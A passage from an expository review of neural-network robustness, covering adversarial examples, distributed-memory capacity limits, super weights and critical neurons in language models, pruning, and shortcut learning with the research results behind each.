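Retraining made CLIP better on ImageNet and worse on the variants, as one would expect if it learned features specific to ImageNet. The averaged model did better than both the original and the retrained model. It got many pictures right that both of them got wrong, as with the brown dog on grass. It was wrong where both of them were right on only about 0.5 per cent of pictures in each dataset.

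In the paper's tests, the retrained model was also far too confident on the variants. On the photographs chosen to fool an earlier network, it was right 37 per cent of the time but its average confidence was above 70 per cent, so its mistakes could dominate the averaged model's predictions. Retraining with two techniques that discourage overconfidence raised the averaged model's score on the variants to 64.9 per cent. This matters for the second step of the weak-feature argument, that no feature has much effect on the decision. If one group of features has too much influence, it can cancel much of the benefit of diversity.

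These results show that the two models' errors overlap only partly, but they are weaker evidence that the features inside a model fail independently. Lin and colleagues concede that whether, or how much, a model relies on spurious features is hard to tell in real datasets, so nobody can check the probability p or the separate draws directly. The averaged model is also still wrong on more than a third of the variants' pictures.

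### Many small pushes in one direction

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe a classification task in which the right answer y is equally likely to be +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p (unrelated to the p above), which they set at 0.95 for illustration, and equals −y otherwise. There are also d weak features. Each follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and mean ηy, where η is a small positive number, so its average is slightly positive when the answer is +1 and slightly negative when it is −1. Given the answer, all the features are independent.

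Take a classifier that ignores the strong feature and reports the sign of the weak features' average. That average has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d, because independent noise partly cancels. The classifier is right with probability

Φ(η√d)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, this is Φ(3), or 99.9 per cent, even though each of the 10,000 weak features is right only 51.2 per cent of the time on its own.

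If every weak feature shifts by 0.06 towards the wrong answer, each feature's mean moves from 0.03 on the right side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side, and the classifier's accuracy falls to Φ(−3), or 0.1 per cent. Each feature's own accuracy falls only from 51.2 to 48.8 per cent. Someone monitoring one feature would need over a thousand labelled examples to notice the change with any confidence.

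Adding up the features instead of averaging them shows why such a small push is enough. The signal adds up to 10,000 × 0.03 = 300, and the noise to only about 100 because it partly cancels. Pushes that all go the same way add up to 600. If pushes of the same size have random signs, they nearly cancel, adding up to about 6, and accuracy stays between 99.8 and 99.9 per cent.

Most real changes would presumably lie somewhere in between. If a share f of the features moves by 0.06 towards the wrong answer and the rest move by 0.06 towards the right one, accuracy is Φ(9 − 12f):

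| Share pushed the wrong way | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 96.4% |
| 70% | 72.6% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 27.4% |
| 90% | 3.6% |
| 100% | 0.1% |

The classifier does better than a coin toss until the shift pushes three quarters of its features toward the wrong answer, assuming it pushes the other quarter toward the right one. If the other features stay where they were, pushing half of the features the wrong way is enough to reduce accuracy to 50 per cent. Independent pushes would almost never be this lopsided. With 10,000 random signs, the share going the wrong way is nearly always between 49 and 51 per cent.

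Adding features of the same quality does not protect the classifier against a common push. Accuracy still falls to 50 per cent when the push equals η, and the fall is more abrupt. With 10,000 features, accuracy falls from 97.7 to 2.3 per cent as the push grows from 0.01 to 0.05. With a million, the same fall occurs between 0.028 and 0.032. Using more but weaker features makes the classifier easier to disrupt. A million features with η = 0.003 are also 99.9 per cent accurate together, but a push of 0.006 is enough to reverse them.

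Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had already shown, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, that small changes add up in linear classifiers, which multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results. If there are n inputs with weights of average size m, and each input changes by ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by εmn. This rise grows with the number of inputs, even though each input changes by only ε. Random noise of the same size changes the total by zero on average.

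"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. Changing every pixel by a quarter of its full range, in the direction that most harmed accuracy, raised the error rate to 99 per cent, though people can still read such pictures easily. Averaging helped little against changes chosen this way. A group of twelve separately trained digit networks still got 91.1 per cent of the altered pictures wrong.

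*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that the real cause is how close the boundary between the classes lies to the data, not the number of dimensions, because the boundary can be very close even in two dimensions. This is compatible with the example above. For a linear classifier, the straight-line distance from an input to the boundary is the size of the weighted total divided by the length of the weight vector (see the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, 2024). For a typical input in the example, that distance is 0.03/0.01 = 3 standard deviations, which is not small. The shift is twice as long and moves each input from the centre of one class to the centre of the other. It looks tiny only because it is spread over 10,000 features. The change could also be concentrated, since pushing a tenth of the features by 0.3 changes the average as much as pushing all of them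 by 0.03. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) likewise notes that changing only some of a picture's pixels can be enough.

### The theorem and its limits

A cleverer classifier might use the strong feature to protect itself. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in their world this works only at a price. Their Theorem 2.1 says that any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ on ordinary inputs has an accuracy of at most

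δ · p/(1 − p)

against an adversary who can push each feature by 2η or more. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19 per cent accurate under attack, and one that is 96 per cent accurate can reach at most 76 per cent.

This happens because the adversary can make the weak features look exactly as they would if the other answer were right. The strong feature disagrees with the weak ones taken together on about 5 per cent of ordinary inputs, nearly always because the strong feature is wrong. Under attack, they disagree on about 95 per cent of inputs, because the weak features are wrong. The classifier cannot distinguish the two situations. To be 99 per cent accurate on ordinary inputs, it has to follow the weak features in at least four fifths of these disagreements. Under attack, it is therefore right in at most a fifth of the 95 per cent,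 which is 19 per cent of all inputs.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95 per cent accurate on both ordinary and attacked inputs, and the theorem shows that no classifier with that accuracy on ordinary inputs can do better under attack. But ordinary training does not find this classifier. A second theorem in the paper shows that when the weak features are slightly stronger, a standard type of linear classifier trained in the usual way is more than 99 per cent accurate on ordinary inputs and less than 1 per cent accurate under attack. Training on attacked inputs gives the weak features no weight. The paper reports a similar result for real digits, where a classifier trained normally to separate 5s from 7s put weight even on pixels very slightly connected to the answer, while one trained on attacked pictures dropped every pixel whose connection was below a certain strength.

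The theorem holds for one invented distribution. It assumes that the strong feature is sometimes wrong, that the adversary's changes are too small to reverse it, and that no other feature withstands them. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they have in effect assumed away any classifier that is both very accurate and robust. If the strong feature were always right (p = 1), a classifier using it alone would be both, and the bound would no longer limit robust accuracy.

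In *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019) change one of these assumptions by supposing that the adversary cannot alter k of the weak features. The octagonal shape of a stop sign might be one such feature, if any change to the shape would produce a different sign. If k is at least 9/η², those k features together are more than 99 per cent accurate, and the conflict between accuracy and robustness largely disappears.

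This helps more when the features are stronger. With η = 0.1, 900 protected features are enough. With η = 0.03, it takes 10,000, which is all the weak features in the example above. Protecting half of them would allow 98.3 per cent accuracy, but only if the classifier used that half alone. A plain average of all 10,000 would have 50 per cent accuracy, because the pushed half would exactly cancel the protected half.

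The adversary also knows the right answer, and pushes the features in opposite directions for the two classes. Ordinary changes may not do that. If a change in lighting lowers every weak feature by 0.06 whatever the answer is, the classifier gets nearly every +1 wrong and nearly every −1 right, so its accuracy is 50 per cent. The same happens in the tank story, where the network does no better than chance on the Pentagon's photographs. To bring accuracy close to zero, the connection between the features and the answer would have to reverse, for example if the Pentagon had photographed its tanks in sunshine and its empty woods under cloud.

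The 0.1 per cent is therefore not a forecast for everyday use. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) points out that robustness to adversarial examples has not carried over to robustness under distribution shift, which suggests that the two problems differ in practice. Lin and colleagues average over random shifts because theories that judge a model by its worst possible shift cannot explain why averaged models do so well. Their analysis gives the expected result when nothing coordinates the features' failures, while the adversarial analysis gives the result when the failures are perfectly coordinated.

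### Independence in training is not independence under shift

Both models start with features that are independent given the right answer. In the example with ten thousand weak features, the shift changes the features' means together, but their random variation stays independent. A researcher who measured correlations between the features within each class, before or after the shift, would find none.

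The same holds for the camels, cows and dogs. During training every feature indicates the right class, so the training data is identical whether the six spurious features later share one draw or have six separate ones. No amount of that data could show whether the classifier will be 97.3 per cent or 40 per cent accurate after the shift.

Even an occasional common cause can raise the error rate substantially. Suppose that one shift in ten moves all six features together and the other nine move them separately, with p = 0.9 throughout. The correlation between any two features' failures is then only 0.1, but the combined model's error rate rises from 2.7 to 8.4 per cent. About 71 per cent of its errors come from the shifts that move all six features together.

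To learn how often such shifts happen, researchers have to observe the features as real conditions change, or know enough about the world to say what could make them change together.

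## What happens when parts of a network are damaged or overloaded

Much of the confidence that distributed networks fail gracefully comes from studies of damage, in which the network changes and its inputs stay the same. In 1929 the psychologist Karl Lashley reported that removing parts of a rat's cortex gradually worsened its performance instead of wiping out particular skills. James McClelland, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton thought Lashley had overstated how interchangeable the parts of the cortex are, but they saw similar behaviour in artificial networks. In 1986 they wrote that recall in a simple distributed memory "degrades gracefully both under degraded input and under damage". Loosemore drew on this claim.

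One example is a network that links the sight of a rose to its smell. Four input units represent the sight as a pattern of +1s and −1s, and four output units represent the smell in the same way. Every input unit connects to every output unit with a strength of +0.25 or −0.25, set so that each input contributes a quarter of the output's correct value of +1 or −1. If one input unit fails, every output keeps the right sign at three quarters of its former strength. In a network with thousands of units, losing a few at random has little effect on recall, because each memory is spread across all the units.

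The same sixteen connections can also store the sight and smell of a steak. McClelland and his co-authors write, about a similar model, that errors in a cue are not fatal "unless they make the probe point to the wrong memory". The sights of the rose and the steak differ in two of the four input units. If those two units drop to zero when the input is a rose, two outputs are still correct and the other two are zero. If the two units switch sign instead, the input becomes identical to the sight of a steak, and the network produces the complete smell of steak.

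### Overloading a distributed memory

The physicist John Hopfield's network of 1982 is also a distributed memory, but it can fail very suddenly. It has N units, each set to +1 or −1, and every unit connects to every other. To store a pattern, the network strengthens the connection between two units if they agree in that pattern and weakens it if they disagree. After P patterns, the connection between units i and j is

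W_ij = (1/N) · (sum over all stored patterns of ξ_i · ξ_j)

where ξ_i is the value of unit i in a pattern. To recall a pattern, the network starts from an incomplete or noisy version. Each unit adds up the values of the others, weighted by its connections to them, and takes the sign of the total. This repeats until nothing changes.

When the network is in one of its stored patterns, the total at each unit is the right value, +1 or −1, plus crosstalk, which is the contribution from all the other patterns. *Learning About Learning* (2026) explains that crosstalk is a sum of about NP random +1s and −1s, divided by N. Its typical size is √(NP)/N, or √α, where α = P/N is the number of patterns per unit. A unit flips to the wrong value if the crosstalk has the opposite sign and is larger than 1 in size, which has probability Φ(−1/√α). This probability rises smoothly as the network stores more patterns,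 and at α = 0.138 it is only 0.36 per cent.

The sudden failure comes from what happens next. Each flipped unit weakens the signal that the other units receive, so more of them flip. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky worked out where this ends in a very large network that stores random patterns. If a share Φ(−y) of the units is wrong once the network settles, y has to satisfy

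y√α = 1 − 2Φ(−y) − 2y·φ(y)

where φ(y) is the height of the bell curve at y. Without the last two terms, this is the formula for the first step. Those terms represent the errors feeding back into the network. Above about 0.138 patterns per unit, the only solution is y = 0, which means no recall at all. *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics* derives the limit from an equivalent equation.

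| Patterns per unit | Units wrong after one step | Units wrong after settling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0004% | 0.0004% |
| 0.10 | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| 0.12 | 0.19% | 0.34% |
| 0.13 | 0.28% | 0.64% |
| just under 0.138 | 0.36% | 1.6% |
| 0.15 | 0.49% | recall lost |

Later calculations with fewer simplifications put the limit at 0.144 and then 0.1382, according to *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem*. The network keeps nearly all its patterns until it passes the limit, then loses nearly all of them, according to *Dynamic Capacity Estimation in Hopfield Networks* (2017). The patterns are lost together because they all share the same connections, which is also why no single unit matters much.

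Random damage can also push a network past its capacity limit. Deleting a share f of the units leaves a smaller Hopfield network with the same number of patterns, so its load, the number of patterns per unit, rises from α to α/(1−f). A network with a load of 0.05 can lose half its units and still get 99.9 per cent of each pattern right on the units that remain. If it loses two thirds of them, its load rises to 0.15, above the limit of 0.138, and it recalls nothing. So the same network can fail gradually or all at once, depending on how close it is to its limit. Modern networks learn differently and the 0.138 limit does not apply to them, but the example shows that distributed storage alone can't guarantee gradual failure.

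### One weight among billions

Language models have billions of weights, the numbers that set the strength of their connections. Researchers often measure damage to these models by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model's prediction of the next piece of text is as uncertain as an even choice among ten options.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single weight from the model Llama-7B turned its output into gibberish. Perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1 to 35.1 per cent, with scores on several of them close to guessing. When they kept this "super weight" and instead removed the 7,000 largest other weights, perplexity was 6.08 and accuracy 69.2 per cent.

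The super weight is in an early layer, where it produces one enormous activation that persists through the rest of the network. This seems to hold down the probability of very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model put 81.4 per cent on "cold", while the damaged one preferred "the", at 9 per cent. Putting the enormous activation back by hand recovered only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so it is not the whole explanation. But the super weight is clearly a common cause inside the network, since nearly everything the model does depends on it. (It is a connection and not a feature of the input, so it doesn't directly contradict Loosemore's premise that each feature has a small effect.)

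Qin, Yu and colleagues looked for small groups of neurons, the network's units, with the same importance. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) they report that silencing between 3 and 45 chosen neurons was enough to cripple each of 21 models. They counted a tenfold rise in perplexity as a collapse, though most of the rises were far larger. In two small Llama models they also tried every combination of the four neurons they had found:

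| Neurons silenced | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Somebody who had tested these neurons one at a time, or even in pairs, would have concluded that the model hardly needed them.

Silencing up to 1,000 neurons at random made three large models only gradually worse, but random damage is very unlikely to reveal a weakness that depends on a few particular neurons. One of those models has about 1.1 billion neurons, of which three are critical, and a random sample of 1,000 would include all three about once in a billion billion tries.

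It is unclear how common super weights are in newer models. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the collapse in five models by removing weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. Removing the largest weights from five other models had no effect, and they conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. But Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for spikes in activation, and a super weight need not be the largest weight, so this test may have missed some. Qin and colleagues crippled one of the five unaffected models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, by silencing eleven neurons.

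Some evidence suggests that a network's design affects how well it withstands damage. In a mixture-of-experts model, each piece of text passes through only a few of many specialised subnetworks, and training penalises the model for relying too heavily on any of them. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, removed candidate super weights from several such models, and only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text. Wesel suspects that Qwen3-MoE's looser penalty lets its subnetworks specialise more, but has not tested this.

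### Removing half the network

Developers also remove weights on purpose, which is called pruning, to make models smaller and faster. They normally remove the weights that seem to matter least, so this is about the gentlest kind of damage to a network. Even so, accuracy often drops sharply after holding steady through much of the pruning. *Breaking the Compression Barrier* (2026) finds this sharp drop with several pruning methods, at about 98 per cent of weights removed in VGG16, an older image classifier, and at about 60 per cent in a more recent type, the vision transformer.

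Language models usually get sharply worse once somewhere between 50 and 70 per cent of their weights are removed. *The Unseen Frontier* (2025) argued that this was a flaw in the pruning methods and not a limit of the models, and later results support that. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama-2-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.47 when intact. A common method that removes the weights in one go raised this to 26 at 70 per cent removed and 1,514 at 90 per cent. When they removed weights gradually and kept training the rest, perplexity was 7.5 at 70 per cent, 11.6 at 90 per cent and 19.7 at 99 per cent. So a small fraction of the weights can preserve most of a model's performance if they are retrained, but a network given an unusual input has to respond without retraining.

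Random removal on this scale also does a lot of damage. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, without retraining it. Removing a random 30 per cent of its neurons raised perplexity from 11.5 to 102. Perplexity rose to 140 when they removed a random 30 per cent of its attention heads, which carry information between words, but only to 23 when they instead removed the heads with the smallest weights.

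They also tested whether the model could complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where it should rate "Mary" as more likely than "John". The intact model got 94.8 per cent of these right, and earlier research had identified 26 attention heads that perform the task. Removing the 30 per cent of neurons with the smallest weights left all 26 heads in place, but accuracy fell to 17.7 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, because the heads that normally copy the right name now copied the wrong one. With 70 per cent of neurons removed, accuracy rose back to 42.2 per cent, apparently because the damaged model rated the two names as almost equally likely.

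This is the most worrying result for the weak-feature argument, because the heads all depended on the same damaged information, so their errors did not cancel out. Perplexity was a poor indicator of this failure, since at 75 it was lower than after heads were removed at random. The cause is less certain. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the failure to the loss of the largest neurons, but they describe their method as removing the smallest.

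### Neurons that fall silent

The case for redundancy is strongest when failures are random. Lynch (2025), in *Multi-Neuron Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Spiking Neural Networks*, analyzes a model in which m neurons represent each concept and fire when enough of the neurons for the concept's parts are firing. Before recognition starts, each neuron fails with a small probability q, independently of the others, and a failed neuron never fires. Lynch proves that most of a concept's neurons will still fire with high probability, even if some of the parts are missing from the input, and that this probability rises with m.

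The chance of losing more than a fifth of a concept's neurons falls very quickly as the number of neurons grows. Suppose each neuron fails independently with probability 0.1. If a concept has 100 neurons, the chance that more than 20 fail is less than 1 in 1,000. If it has 1,000, the chance that more than 200 fail is less than 1 in 10^19. As with a majority vote, though, extra neurons don't protect against a common cause that silences them all.

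The proofs also rely on failed neurons being silent. If 60 of the 100 neurons that should vote for "cat" fall silent, "cat" still wins 40 to 0, but if those 60 vote for "dog" instead, "dog" wins 60 to 40. A strange input can easily cause the second kind of failure, because the neurons are working but responding to something misleading.

### Damage with the inputs unchanged

A network's tolerance of damage is poor evidence that it will tolerate a shift in its inputs. A small push shared by all its features makes the classifier with 10,000 weak features wrong almost every time, but deleting half of those features at random only lowers its accuracy from 99.9 to 98.3 per cent. Deleting nine tenths lowers it to 83 per cent. The remaining features still favour the correct answer on average because the inputs still come from the conditions in which those features work.

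Damage studies are better at finding the parts that many concepts share, such as a super weight or a handful of critical neurons, but they don't show whether any input could disturb those parts in the same way. Faumi and Sumanathilaka warn that a pruned model may pass its ordinary tests and show the damage only when its inputs change. They did not test this, which would require changing the network and its inputs in the same experiment.

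## Which features trained networks rely on

The weak-feature argument assumes that a trained network's concept uses many features, but training does not guarantee this. If one or two features are enough to get the training examples right, the network need not use the rest. A concept with a thousand features available may depend on very few of them, and then it hardly matters whether the others would fail independently.

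### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network also did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the positions changed, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use the objects' positions instead of their shapes.

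A network could classify the training pictures by at least three features, including shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it passes tests on similar pictures but fails in different conditions. The rule a network learns also depends on its design. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have used position in this way.

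A classifier only has to tell apart the classes in its training data, so it can use any feature that separates them, even one that people wouldn't use to define the object. Ordinary photographs contain many of these shortcuts. Networks have failed to recognise cows on a beach and have labelled empty green hills as a herd of grazing sheep. Standard networks also classify a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant.

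But a shortcut can consist of many features. A network may well detect grass through hundreds of weak features that all disappear together on a beach, like the many effects of cloud in the tank story.

### One simple feature and 249 complex ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they knew every useful feature, so that they could find out how many a network uses. In one dataset, each example has 50 features, any one of which is enough to tell the two classes apart. The first feature is simple, because it is positive for one class and negative for the other. The other 49 are more complex, because their values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes, so a network has to learn four boundaries instead of one.

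After training, the researchers scrambled some features by replacing their values with values from randomly chosen examples, which removes any connection to the right answer. They then measured how well the network ranked one class above the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.5 when they scrambled the simple feature, but it stayed at 1.0 when they scrambled all 49 complex features, and the network's outputs hardly changed.

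The result was the same with 249 complex features, even though the networks could learn them. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from the data, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100 per cent accuracy with the complex ones.

The team found the same pattern in pictures. Each picture had a handwritten digit in its top half and a vehicle in its bottom half, with a 0 always above a car and a 1 above a truck. Four types of image classifier learned to sort the pictures perfectly using only the digit. Scrambling the vehicles had no effect, although one of the four, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

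Shah and colleagues call this tendency simplicity bias, and it can persist even when the simple feature is less reliable than the complex ones. In another dataset, they made the simple feature uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so a network using it alone could be right at most 95 per cent of the time. Each complex feature was perfectly reliable. The trained networks scored about 94 to 95 per cent on new examples and fell to 50 per cent when the researchers scrambled the simple feature. Averaging separately trained networks did not solve the problem, because they had all learned the same simple feature.

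These experiments count against the premise, but they differ in one respect from the case Loosemore describes. Every feature in them was enough by itself, or nearly enough, whereas a network with only weak features would have to combine many of them to get its training examples right. Ordinary training can produce such combinations. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, it led the network to rely on many weak features rather than a strong one. Training seems to favour features that are quick to learn, and whether that means one feature or thousands depends on the data.

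### Gradient starvation

One explanation for this preference is gradient starvation, a term that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced. The gradient is the set of small adjustments that training makes to a network's weights. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability p for the right answer. With the usual training method, each example changes the weight of feature j in proportion to

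(1 − p) · x_j

where x_j is the value of the feature, counted as positive if it points to the right answer. The factor 1 − p is the same for every feature. At the start of training p is about 0.5. Once a fast feature has raised it to 0.99, this factor is fifty times smaller, so the example teaches the network fifty times less about every other feature, however useful the others might be.

Suppose a logistic classifier has two features that always point to the right answer, one with values of +1 or −1 and the other with values of +0.1 or −0.1, and both weights start at zero. The large feature's weight grows ten times as fast, and each unit of that weight adds ten times as much to the total, so the feature's contribution grows a hundred times as fast. When the classifier reaches a probability of 0.99, which requires a total of about 4.6, the large feature contributes 4.55 and the small one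 0.045. Without the large feature, training to the same probability would have made the small one contribute the whole 4.6. If the large feature later points the wrong way, the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.989, because the small feature contributes too little to offset it.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) study a simplified neural network with two features whose learning is linked. They prove that strengthening the stronger feature makes the trained network respond less to the weaker one.

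They also trained a network to separate two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When they moved the classes slightly apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them, the network stopped using the vertical position. Neither longer training nor several standard techniques for improving generalisation made the network use it again. So a small change in the training data can determine whether a network uses a feature.

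One remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that it stops learning. In one experiment, the network had to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label in 80 or 90 per cent of the training pictures but in only 10 per cent of the test pictures. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that used only shape could be right at most 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy on the test pictures was 23.7 per cent with ordinary training and 68.4 per cent with the penalty.

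The network trained with the penalty still used colour. On pictures with colour but no digit, its accuracy was 9.4 per cent, as bad as the ordinary network's. But it was less confident about colour and had also learned shape, so shape could usually outweigh a misleading colour. This supports part of Loosemore's argument, because a decision based on more features could stay correct when one of them misled. The result is less impressive as a practical method, because the researchers chose the penalty's strength by looking at the test conditions.

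### Features that a network encodes but does not use

A network can learn a feature without using it in its decisions. If a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity can predict the feature accurately, the network encodes it. To check whether a decision uses the feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the network's answer changes, as Shah and colleagues did.

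The two tests can give very different results. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. About 95 per cent of the training birds in the standard version are on the matching background, but they also trained a network on a version where all of them were. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classified least well, was only 38.4 per cent. With the same kinds of birds against plain grey, its worst-group accuracy was 94 per cent. The network could recognise the birds, but a misleading background often outweighed them.

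The last layer of such a network weighs the features from the earlier layers and produces the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers as they were and trained a new last layer on a small, balanced set of examples, in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the answer. They did this for four tasks:

| Task | Spurious feature | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
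|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

They also returned to the two-part pictures of Shah and colleagues. When the digit in the top half matched the answer in every training picture, networks misclassified every picture in the worst group of mismatched ones. Yet a new last layer could identify the ignored bottom half accurately if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, though less accurately if it showed a car or truck. If as few as 1 per cent of the training pictures were mismatched, it identified even the vehicles almost as accurately as a network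 trained on them alone. So the networks in the earlier experiments probably contained more information about the bottom half than their answers suggested.

This is good evidence against the claim that training discards everything except the simplest feature. But it does not support the premise of the weak-feature argument, because only the features that affect a decision can protect it. A feature with almost no weight, however well the network encodes it, cannot offset a misleading one. Retraining the last layer changes the weights, but it requires examples in which the shortcut fails, and nobody can supply those for a case that nobody has thought of.

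The improvement also did not come from using more features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the new last layer with a penalty that drops unhelpful features, so it probably used fewer than the old layer did.

Retraining the last layer has limits too. On pictures where shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin, a standard ImageNet classifier classified by shape in 21.4 per cent of cases. Retraining only the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34 per cent, while training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4 per cent.

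### Larger models and more pretraining

All these networks are small by current standards. Larger models have room for more features, and their training data should contain more cases in which a given shortcut fails. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested whether greater scale helps in 194 models that match pictures with text, the largest with 3.6 billion parameters. They used ImageNet to measure general accuracy, a hair-colour test with gender as the only shortcut, and UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts, the background and an extra object. UrbanCars might show a pickup truck on a city street beside a traffic light, where both the street and the light suggest a city car.

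The table shows how closely performance followed model size and the amount of training data. A value of 1 would mean that models with more parameters or more training data always did better, and a value of 0 would mean there was no relation. For the two tests with shortcuts, performance means accuracy on the group where the model did worst.

| | ImageNet | One shortcut | Two shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
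| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones did 4.2 points worse on UrbanCars on average, but the results varied widely and the larger model did better in nearly half of the comparisons. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of performance on UrbanCars. Two models that scored about 83 per cent on ImageNet scored 86.4 and 31.2 per cent on the worst UrbanCars group.

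Better training data seems to help more. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7 per cent on that group, compared with 54.1 per cent for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The two averages come from different sets of models, so the filtering may not account for the whole difference.

*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) reports a similar limit for reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters all did poorly on the hardest shift, although the largest was the most accurate overall.

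*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee et al., 2025) collected 124 shortcuts from real photographs, such as an umbrella that makes a model answer "rainy" on a sunny day. None of the 15 vision-language models tested got more than 37.9 per cent of the original questions right, and guessing would get 40.7 per cent. The scores make the models look worse than they are, because the team built the test from questions GPT-4o had already got wrong.

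Their training experiment is better evidence. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on some of the shortcuts raised its accuracy from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent on others that were not in the training data. The model could presumably detect the relevant details even before this, as with the birds in Waterbirds. But its overall performance on ordinary questions fell by 14 per cent, which suggests it had been using shortcuts to answer those too.

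Language models can learn to use sentence structure as a shortcut. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, trained versions of the language model OLMo 2 on facts from Wikipedia, giving each kind of fact its own grammatical pattern. The models completed 92 to 94 per cent of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern, and 40 to 51 per cent in a pattern that belonged to another kind of fact. Accuracy fell by 51 points for the model with 1 billion parameters and by 54 points for the one with 13 billion. Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the pattern hardly changed accuracy.

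However, the researchers deliberately worded the sentences so vaguely that the pattern was almost the only clue to which fact they wanted. The effect may be much smaller in ordinary use. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, changing the pattern lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from 61 to 46 per cent, but lowered that of the much larger Llama 4 Maverick only from 84 to 81 per cent.

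Preserving what a model learned in pretraining may also reduce its reliance on shortcuts. *Belief-Sim* (2026) compares fine-tuning only a model's output layer with fine-tuning all its weights. Removing a shortcut cue almost never changed the answers of models with only the output layer fine-tuned, but it changed 11 per cent of answers in the most affected fully fine-tuned model.

A result near zero may mean that the model ignores the cue, or that it uses the cue along with many others that give the same answer. To tell these apart, researchers would have to remove the cues together as well as one at a time. The critical neurons in Llama, for example, looked unimportant until Qin and colleagues silenced all four. These studies of larger models measure how much a decision depends on particular cues. They don't count the features behind it, so they cannot show whether larger models use more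 features.

### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers train a language model on example answers and then often use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding correct answers does not reliably remove shortcuts that lead to wrong ones.

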